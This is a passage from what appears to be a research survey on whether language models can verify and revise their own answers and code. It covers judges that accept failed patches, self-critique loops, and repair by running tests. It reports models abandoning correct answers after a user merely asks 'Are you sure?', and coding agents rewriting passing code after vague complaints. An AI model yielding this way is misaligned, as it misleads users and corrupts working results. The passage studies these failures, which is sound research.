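Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, applied this measure to 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct answer on only 41.9%, recovering 36% of the headroom. These figures imply that a single attempt was correct about 35% of the time, so the model gained 7 of a possible 20 percentage points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

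GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer available on 47 problems and chose one on 36. Its success rate was 77% where success was possible, much higher than its 36% overall, but many of those 47 problems were easy enough that even a random choice would often have been right.

Jain also reports that the stronger of the two models left more points unclaimed and concludes that the problem grows with capability, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger judge from another family improved selection by 3.5 points and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points, but these changes represent only three and two of the 86 problems, respectively.

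Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, ran a larger experiment, also in mathematics. Three small models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, wrote four solutions to each problem. When the answers differed, a checker examined them and a fixed rule either picked one or kept the most common answer. The researchers changed only the checker. When the solver checked its own solutions, accuracy was lower than with a simple majority vote, by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH-500 and 2.2 on JEEBench, although the last difference could be due to chance. With gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model, as the checker, accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points.

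Self-checking did worse than voting because the vote was already better evidence. For the self-checkers, the ratio T/F was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. If three attempts agree and the fourth differs, the ratio has to exceed 32 to justify choosing the fourth. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K was 47.5.

Self-checking matched the 85.1% accuracy of a single attempt on GSM8K and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 54.1% on MATH-500. These results are consistent with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found. Whether self-judging appears to work depends on whether it is compared with a single attempt or a vote.

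The transcripts also show how solver and judge can share a misunderstanding. In one problem, the pay was $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. While checking, the solver quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that applied the $4 to every mowing.

The experiment cannot show whether gpt-oss-120b did better because it was stronger, came from a different family, or had reasoning training. It had also helped screen half of the problems, though it improved on the vote in the other half too. In these tests, the checker had to list the conditions behind each solution and mark whether they held. When the researchers let gpt-oss-120b reason freely instead, its gains over the vote rose to 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points.

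### Judging short programs by reading them

Code gives a judge more to examine than a final number does, but it can be hard to read correctly. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied wrong programs that look reasonable in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. They sampled programs from three open models and kept wrong ones that met a weak standard, such as passing at least a tenth of the tests. They then mixed these with an equal number of correct programs, so guessing would score 50%.

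As judges, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored only about 60% and were biased towards accepting programs. GPT-4 scored about 80% without that bias, but it was judging other models' programs. How often a model solved a problem was a weak predictor of how well it judged programs for that problem.

GPT-3.5 was better at solving than at judging on a task that required every opening bracket to have a corresponding closing bracket. It approved a function that only compared the number of opening and closing brackets, so a closing bracket followed by an opening one would pass. When asked to write the function itself, GPT-3.5 correctly required the closing bracket to come later.

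The researchers also asked models to predict a program's output on a given input. When the program was wrong, models other than GPT-4 often gave the output a correct program would have produced. They seem to have inferred the code's purpose and overlooked what it actually did.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite bias, toward rejecting correct code. They showed five models a description with either a correct function or a buggy version. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted only 2% of the buggy functions but rejected 26% of the correct ones. Asking it to explain its verdict raised false rejections to 59%, and also asking for a fix raised them to 73%. Mistral Small, however, rejected fewer correct functions when it had to explain its verdict.

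In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model blamed the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it relied on requirements it had invented. Complaints about style were rare.

These were mostly older models, and errors in the benchmarks' labels may account for some of the rejections. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) therefore revisits the experiment with audited labels. It also cites a test in which some current models were still too strict. The test used modules written in Verilog, a hardware description language, and simulation had confirmed which ones were correct. The 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, but all except one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

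*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) compares 26 models as judges on 5,352 pairs of responses covering code generation, repair and unit tests. The judges don't run the code. Models that reason before answering judged better. However, choosing the better of two programs is easier than deciding whether one program is finished, because the judge can look for differences between the two.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ judge their own programs, which is closer to an agent's situation. Their accuracy as judges rose again on the hardest problems, which the paper takes as a sign that they recognise their mistakes. But nearly all of a model's solutions to very hard problems are wrong, so the models could also have become more accurate by expecting failure in general.

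### Judging patches to real projects

A patch to a large project is harder to judge because much of the relevant code lies outside the patch. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues from 35 versions of one simple coding agent, most of them running on different models. The versions' success rates ranged from 20% to 78%. Each judge was given the project's name, the issue and the patch, then predicted whether the patch would pass the hidden tests.

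For the median agent, the judges Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about two thirds of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The table compares these judges with judges of short functions. Its last column shows how often each judge would be right if half of the solutions were correct, so that guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Judge and task | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy with half correct |
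|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | GPT-4o, HumanEval, verdict only | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Jin and Chen | GPT-4o, HumanEval, with explanation | 0% | 59% | 71% |
| Jin and Chen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP, verdict only | 7% | 59% | 67% |
| Li | GPT-6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 40% | 22% | 69% |
| Li | Gemini 3.5 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 66% | 10% | 62% |
| Li | GPT-5 mini, SWE-bench Verified | 66% | 13% | 60% |

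On these patches, two of the 2026 study's judges do about as well as CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 did on short functions. An acceptance by GPT-6 Sol multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 1.9. An acceptance by either of the other two judges multiplies them by 1.3 or 1.4, similar to the figures for the self-checkers in mathematics. At these error rates, GPT-6 Sol's verdicts on an agent that succeeds 78% of the time would be right about 74% of the time, whereas accepting every patch would be right 78% of the time.

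Even that may overstate the judge's ability, because false acceptance rose with the agent's ability. On the same issues, judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the better agents' successful patches, but by a smaller margin. Li later found the same pattern with eight versions of OpenHands, another coding agent. Judges were also more likely to accept failed patches on issues that few other agents had solved, which are probably the ones where a developer most needs a reliable review.

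The judges in the table's two studies erred in opposite directions and differed in accuracy. One likely reason is the source of the wrong code. Jin and Chen used functions with known or inserted bugs, while Li used serious attempts by agents that could run code and had probably discarded their obvious failures. Most judges in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* were also too willing to accept wrong programs, which models had written and which had passed a weak check. An agent reviewing its own finished patch is judging similar code, so the high false-acceptance rates are more relevant to that use.

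Choosing among patches brings a similarly modest benefit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The attempts succeeded 76.1% of the time on average, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. The chosen patches succeeded 78.2% of the time, which is a quarter of the possible gain. Submitting Claude's patch every time would have solved seven fewer of the 500 issues, a difference of 1.4 points.

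### Whether models favour their own code

The evidence that models are especially lenient towards their own work is weaker for code than for mathematics and medical images. Gu and colleagues found no sign that models judged their own wrong programs less accurately than other models' wrong programs. But most of the models were barely better than guessing on any code, which left little room for a difference.

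*Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to MBPP tasks without telling them who wrote each one. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while the other two judges chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description inside the function), Claude chose it 84% of the time. After the researchers standardised the code style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own solutions.

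A web-agent judge can also appear to favor its own model when that model's failures are more convincing to evaluators in general. In Li's analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert verdicts, a judge based on Claude 3.7 accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. The 15 evaluators in the collection also accepted Claude's failures more often, by 5.0 points on average. The Llama judge accepted Llama's failures less often than other agents', as did all the other evaluators.

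None of this rules out shared misunderstandings, which don't depend on a model preferring its own style. Detecting them would require a comparison like the one in *Verification Mirage*, with models judging one another's failed patches.

### What reading leaves out

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that 37% of the wrong functions that judges accepted contained faulty behaviour they had overlooked, such as a missing check that the description explicitly asked for. Judges also rejected some correct functions because of code they were not shown, even when it belonged to Java's standard library. An agent with access to the project could have looked up that code.

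*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) measured how much such access helps. Its judges compared an agent's patches with the official fix and predicted the test results without running anything. When they could read the tests, judges were right 80–87% of the time after a single look, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93% when it could explore the repository. Some judges still made mistakes because they assumed what a function did instead of tracing its code. An agent at work has neither the official fix nor the hidden tests, so its judgments are unlikely to be as accurate.

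The tests used as ground truth can also be wrong. *SWE-Proof* (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and found counterexamples to a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that had passed the tests. A judge that rejected one of those patches would be right, but a study that relied on the tests would count a false rejection. When flawed tests fail a valid fix, a judge that accepts it looks too lenient.

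These experiments also can't be used to predict how many mistakes the same model would catch if it could run the code. GPT-6 Sol might approve a patch that crashes, even though running a single command would reveal the crash. Running the code would help less with a patch that solves the wrong problem.

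## Experiments on self-critique without outside feedback

An agent that judges its own solution also has to act on that judgment. In a self-critique loop, the model writes an answer, reviews it, and then writes a new answer with the review in its prompt. It may repeat this several times, and it normally decides when to stop. It receives no test results, search results or answer key during the loop.

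Self-critique can miss an error and leave a wrong answer in place. It can also find fault with a correct answer and lead the model to replace it with a wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measures the balance between repairs and damage with two rates. The recovery rate R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate H is the share of correct answers that it breaks. If p is again the share of first answers that are correct, then

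change in accuracy = (1 − p)R − pH

and revision helps only when p is below R / (R + H).

Zhang had Llama 3.1 70B answer 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and then revise its answers. Revision corrected 122 of the 349 wrong answers (35%) but broke 159 of the 2,921 correct ones (5.4%), so accuracy fell about one point from 89%. The model was more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to break a correct one, but it had far more correct answers to begin with. At these rates, revision improves accuracy only for a model that starts below 87%. A model that started at 60% would have gained 11 points.

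H and R depend on T and F, the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If the model revises only rejected solutions, H cannot exceed 1 − T and R cannot exceed 1 − F. If the judge accepts most of the wrong solutions, revision can therefore fix only a few of them, however good the model is at fixing mistakes.

### Gains that came from the answer key

In 2023, several papers reported that models improved greatly by criticising their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the correct answers, which would not normally be available. In two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, the experimenters compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the self-critique loop as soon as they matched, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

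The researchers ran the loop both ways on GSM8K's word problems, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), with at most two rounds of revision. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
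| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key sets H to zero, and it also shows the model when to guess again. On multiple-choice questions, these extra guesses can produce most of the gain without any useful criticism. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the untried options after each wrong answer, two extra guesses would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. With critiques, it reached 89.7%.

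Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. It changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong to right, for a net loss of about 16 correct answers out of 1,319. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 200 problems, had a net loss of 13 correct answers. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to review the answer and "find problems" with it, the model wrongly identified a mistake in its calculation and changed the answer to an incorrect one.

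That instruction implies that there is a problem to find, so the researchers also tried more neutral wording. With "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect", Llama-2 70B still fell from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo fell much less, from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% depending on the prompt, a difference of one to three answers out of 200. These results show that self-critique didn't help GPT-4-Turbo on these word problems, but they are only weak evidence that it did harm.

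Critique also uses extra model calls, which could go towards more attempts instead. Huang and colleagues tested this with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's solutions. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while a majority vote reached 85.3% and 88.2% with the same numbers. The copies seem to have benefited from seeing several answers, but voting made better use of multiple answers than debate did.

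A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. Self-Refine, another 2023 method, included a task in which the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The initial prompt did not make clear that all of them were required, but the feedback step had the model identify the missing ones. In the original experiment, revision raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the initial prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and the same self-critique then lowered coverage to 75.1%. A coding agent could show the same false improvement if its review prompt included a requirement, such as a style rule, that the task description had left out.

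### Puzzles with exact checkers

Multiple-choice questions and word problems leave some doubt about what a critique contributed, because there are few plausible answers to switch to. Stechly and colleagues chose puzzles that have many possible solutions and whose answers an ordinary program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring is a general form of the problem of colouring a map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In Blocksworld, the model plans a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action and "pain" for its precondition.

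GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each. In the self-critique condition, it wrote a solution and judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, a sound verifier judged the solutions instead and returned the first error it found. In a third, the researchers gave no criticism and repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts.

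| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier with feedback | Re-asking, sound verifier | GPT-4's false rejections | GPT-4's false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97% | 1% |

Self-critique improved only the results on Blocksworld. Results on graph colouring collapsed because GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid colouring it judged, kept going, and usually ended with a worse one. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, compared with the 76% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. It accepted 4% of the valid colourings and 7% of the invalid ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was valid.

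GPT-4's written criticisms were also poor. In graph colouring, it reported violations on connections that did not exist and often missed the actual violation. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

Re-asking kept most of the benefit of the sound verifier on Game of 24 and all of it on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. With 25 attempts, it beat the feedback condition on all three and used fewer tokens per attempt because the prompt never grew. Taking the most common of 15 answers barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on any puzzle. The samples often included a correct solution, but voting without an exact check failed to select it.

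In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments, accuracy was 60% when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first faulty step. These results don't fit their conclusion that the content of the feedback hardly mattered. GPT-4 could apparently use specific, correct criticism of a plan, but it was much worse at producing it.

### Letting the model propose and a program check

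These results suggest not relying on the model as its own judge. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) describe LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes a plan and a set of external critics examines it. Any objections go back into the prompt, and the loop continues until every critic accepts the plan. If the critics are sound, any plan the loop returns satisfies the formal specification. The loop may never return one, because that depends on the model eventually proposing a valid plan.

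In this design, models can also translate a plan into the notation that a critic requires, or help people write the formal description of the problem, which a person then corrects. The machine-checked mathematical proofs of 2026 follow the same division of labour. A model finds the argument, and a proof checker tests every step of a formal version.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued more broadly that language models cannot plan by themselves at all, but later results count against this claim. GPT-4 solved about 35% of a standard set of 600 Blocksworld problems, while *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8%. On much harder problem sets, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that the o1 models still made mistakes on their own and seemed to gain more from a sound verifier's feedback than earlier models had.

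The bigger limitation is that somebody has to write the verifier. An arithmetic verifier takes a few lines of code, but a bug report does not come with a complete specification to check a fix against. Stechly and colleagues expect real systems to use many partial critics, each checking what it can. Type checkers, linters and test suites already do this for code.

### Finding the error and fixing it

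A model might fail at self-critique because it can't find its errors or because it can't correct them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, tracking swapped objects and closing brackets in the right order. For most of the tasks, human annotators marked the first faulty step and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

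Five models then had to name the first faulty step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 53%. PaLM 2, the only one reviewing its own work, reached 25% at most. When the prompts required a separate verdict on every step, with reasoning, models had more chances to object and raised far more false alarms on solutions without mistakes.

To test correction, the researchers had PaLM 2 rewrite the step that the annotators had marked, up to eight times, until it produced something different. The model then continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected between 5% and 22%, so part of the improvement came merely from trying again.

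"Can correct them" is therefore generous. Even when given the exact location of the error, PaLM 2 repaired fewer than half of its wrong answers on every task. Human annotators supplied that location, so it was privileged information, much like the answer key in RCI and Reflexion. Revision also made up to 11% of the correct answers wrong, because some of them contained a faulty step too. The researchers calculate that on the object-tracking task, where the method worked best, a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

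The experiment still suggests that the main weakness is finding errors. In simulations with an imperfect error-finder, backtracking began to improve results on most tasks once the error-finder was right about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than that overall. For some programming errors, a crash report names the line that failed, but a model that only rereads its code has to find that line itself.

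### Answers abandoned under challenge

In the loops so far, the model had to come up with the objection itself. In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), a model answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer without giving a reason, using a line such as "Are you sure?". Across ten models, seven tasks and more than 67,000 conversations, models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

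Every model changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, so a switch was some evidence that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4 abandoned 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones. Even if every abandoned wrong answer had become right, switching would have raised GPT-4's accuracy only from a starting point below about 74%, and it started at 88%. The wording of the challenge also made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

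This is partly a test of deference, because a user's objection is a social signal in a way that a model's own review is not. But models can also be swayed by arguments presented as their own. *Who Flips?* (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed these in a fresh session to a model that had just answered correctly. Seven frontier models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. All seven did so more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself, by 7 points on average. A mistaken self-critique could likewise lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

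Reasoning models are better at keeping a correct answer when challenged, but the improvement varies by model. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine of them on 700 multiple-choice questions and followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 abandoned 33 of its 578 correct answers at least once, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS abandoned 30 of 621. Claude 4.5, which had the highest initial accuracy, abandoned 347 of 664. In many of these cases, the model later returned to the correct answer. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model.

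Longer reasoning doesn't always protect the model's final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched on, the written reasoning was still correct in about half of the cases where the answer flipped to a wrong one. With reasoning off, the figure was 11–15%. Where the reasoning was still correct, the model had apparently worked out the right answer again and then conceded anyway.

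Coding agents also make unnecessary changes to working code. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes an agent whose code passed all 153 tests. After a simulated user complained without naming a failing case, the agent rewrote the code, and the new code failed three of the tests. In longer coding sessions, agents running on four Gemini models edited their files after 56–80% of mistaken complaints.

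Bui also had five Gemini models judge whether the same patch met each of its requirements, before and after a complaint of this kind. The models reversed 12.2% of their judgments on requirements that the patch did meet. Their confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether or not the requirement was met. Similarly, when Kaddour and colleagues told a reviewer to look for bugs, the reviewer's estimates dropped for both good and bad patches.

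Telling an agent to stand its ground is a poor remedy because the agent then ignores real bug reports as well. Bui had the agent write down its main claims, its confidence in each, the checks behind them, and a rule for using this record later, all before it read the complaint. In patch review, the reversals fell from 744 of 6,074 to 1 of 6,130. In a separate test on reports and calculations, mistaken complaints led agents to spoil 55% of acceptable drafts. That fell to 45% when agents wrote the record after reading the complaint, and to 12% when they wrote it beforehand.

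The results come from one company's models and from simulated users whose complaints were mostly brief and vague. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none of its 15 acceptable drafts without the record and one with it. But the method takes little work, and an agent could also use it before asking for a hostile review of its own patch, so that it can weigh the review against evidence it has already written down.

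### Objections to the negative results

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this literature up to May 2024 and found fault with studies on both sides. Much of the positive evidence relied on correct labels or on careless prompts for the first answers. Self-Refine, for instance, gave the model mismatched examples for some first drafts and proper ones for the revisions. Excluding such studies, the survey found no major work showing a prompted model improving its own answers on general tasks. Like Tyen and colleagues, it identifies the bottleneck as generating reliable feedback, which models can usually use when they have it.

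The same standard applies to failures. Most studies of self-critique used short, generic review prompts, so a negative result might only show that cursory critique doesn't work. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask researchers who report failure to use strong critique prompts and to state clearly when they have withheld tools that would be available in practice. By that standard, all the experiments on puzzles and word problems test coding agents under weaker conditions than in practice, where agents can usually run their programs.

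The survey also identifies tasks on which self-critique should work. When asked to name several politicians born in New York, a model can check each name with a separate question that is easier than producing the list. Other tasks, such as Game of 24, have a condition that is trivial to test. Yet Game of 24 is one of the puzzles on which self-critique made GPT-4's results worse. An easy check helps only if the model does it correctly, and GPT-4 rejected a fifth of the correct expressions.

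A better critique prompt can change that. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld. They listed every action with its preconditions and effects in the prompt, and told the model to check each action's preconditions in order and write down the resulting state. They kept rejected plans and their critiques in the prompt for the next attempt.

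With no outside verifier, self-critique raised Gemini's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%. On a difficult set of package-delivery problems, Gemini improved from 18.9% to only 32.8%, and Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld. When Gemini took a majority vote over five critiques of each plan, its Blocksworld results came close to those with a perfect validator.

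The Blocksworld result is the clearest counterexample to the claim that self-critique cannot work. It is also a special case, because the prompt gives the model a critique procedure it can follow almost mechanically. Huang and colleagues' question about unequal prompts still applies, because a planner told to track the state after every move might make fewer mistakes even without critique. For code, the nearest equivalent is to trace a particular input through a function line by line. This works as well as the Blocksworld critique only if the expected output is as clear as a required stack of blocks.

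### Repeats on newer models

Nearly all of the original experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and later results are more mixed. Zhang ran one round of revision on 29 open-weight models, including several trained to reason at length. Accuracy fell in most cases on BoolQ (20 of 28), but in fewer than half on GSM8K (10 of 28) and on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference (9 of 26).

Some of the gains are suspect. The largest on GSM8K was for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 17% to 43%, but this model normally scores far above 17% on grade-school problems. Its first attempts probably suffered from a problem that had little to do with reasoning, such as the format of the answers. Even with the overall gain, revision made 44 of the 230 initially correct answers wrong.

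The reasoning models give better evidence. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs repaired 130 of its 270 wrong answers on GSM8K and broke 44 of its 1,049 correct ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5% accuracy, repaired 27 answers and broke 31, but about half of its first attempts ran out of tokens before the reasoning was complete, so this was not a fair test of critiquing finished answers.

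*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and mostly larger models and found consistent benefits on one kind of task, satisfiability (SAT) problems. In these, the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A proposed setting is easy to check clause by clause. The table shows how revision affected results on SAT and on a multiple-choice subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Figures are percentages of all questions.

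| Model and task | Correct before | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

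On SAT, the models clearly recognised correct variable assignments, since they hardly ever abandoned one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its correct answers, but its score still rose slightly because it had so few correct answers to begin with. Guessing again would produce roughly this result, and the gain was small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly as many changes for the worse as for the better.

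On a reasoning benchmark, revision also tended to help more on subtasks whose answers other models had rated easier to verify. The Gemini Pro models, which had the highest initial scores, improved only modestly on this benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam. They had less room to improve, and they may already have corrected what they could while solving, as Lu and colleagues suggest for reasoning models in general. The study didn't compare revision with majority voting, so it cannot show that revision was the best use of the extra computation.

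In a test with no user involved, Bui's agents answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Before submitting an answer, the model listed the claims its draft depended on, rated its confidence in each, and re-examined the weakest. It changed the draft only if it found a definite contradiction or a calculation error. Accuracy rose from 9.4% to 14.4% for the weakest of four Gemini models and from 45.6% to 46.6% for the strongest. The models' overconfidence also fell by 11 to 21 points.

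## Experiments in which the model runs its programs

Running a program gives a model new information from outside, which self-critique does not. Suppose the task is to rotate a list right by k places, so that rotating [1, 2, 3] by one place gives [3, 1, 2]. For a small, self-contained function like this, the repair loop has five steps.

1. The model writes a function that moves the first k items to the end of the list.
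2. An isolated environment runs the function on [1, 2, 3] with k = 1, and it returns [2, 3, 1].
3. A test compares this result with the expected output, [3, 1, 2], and fails.
4. The model explains the fault, which is that the function rotates the list to the left.
5. The model rewrites the function to move the last k items to the front, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Running a function shows only what it did. The expected output and the diagnosis of any error have to come from somewhere else. A crash is a partial exception, because it usually shows that something is wrong even if nobody has specified the right answer.

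The repaired function passes the test, but it may still be wrong, because the test doesn't cover values of k greater than the length of the list. In Python, the most obvious implementation leaves [1, 2, 3] unchanged when k is 4, although rotating by four places should again give [3, 1, 2].

### Early gains with supplied tests

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported an early positive result. The prompts included a few worked examples that showed a model how to explain, judge and fix its code. One task was to translate 560 functions in the TransCoder dataset from C++ to Python, and the model could use all ten tests for each function. Another was to solve 500 MBPP problems, where the model could use only one of the three tests for each problem.

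The table gives accuracy in per cent. In both repair conditions, the model explained its code before revising it. Codex was an early OpenAI model for programming.

| Model and task | First program | Repair without running tests | Repair with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.0 | 90.4 |
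| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

Test results helped every model on both tasks. Without them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs. When Codex judged its MBPP programs without running or explaining them, its accuracy fell to 57.6%.

The TransCoder results have the same weakness as the self-critique experiments that used an answer key, because the tests that graded the final program were also used to decide when to stop. Telling the model only that its program was wrong raised Codex from 80.4% to 89.3%, about three quarters of its full gain. GPT-4 got only about a quarter of its gain this way, so it seems to have made real use of the failing tests and explanations. The MBPP results are better evidence of repair, because two of the three tests stayed hidden.

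Crash fixes made up 38% of GPT-3.5's successful repairs on TransCoder and 31% of GPT-4's on MBPP. The other repairs fixed wrong outputs, which the model could detect because the tests included the correct outputs.

In a third task, the model had no expected outputs to check its programs against. It wrote a query for each question in Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases, then ran it and saw the first rows of the result. One example in the paper asks which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. A query that required a single order to have both statuses returned an empty table, which exposed the mistake. The next version selected customers with at least one order of each status. But most wrong queries return plausible results. Codex improved from 81.3% to 84.1%, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an open model called StarCoder gained at most 1.1 points.

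### Repairing a program or writing another

A repair uses a call to the model that could instead generate a new program. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared these two uses of the same sampling budget. The experiments used HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark of Python problems ranging from introductory exercises to competition tasks. If a program failed, the model received either an error message or an input with the wrong and expected outputs. It then explained the fault and wrote a repair.

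On APPS, GPT-4 did best when it started with many different programs. With ten programs and one repair of each, the chance that at least one of the 20 passed was 1.05 times the chance with 20 fresh programs. With two programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times the chance with 22 fresh programs. GPT-4's largest relative improvement was 8%. GPT-3.5 improved only marginally on APPS overall, but its success rate on competition problems rose by up to 34% in relative terms.

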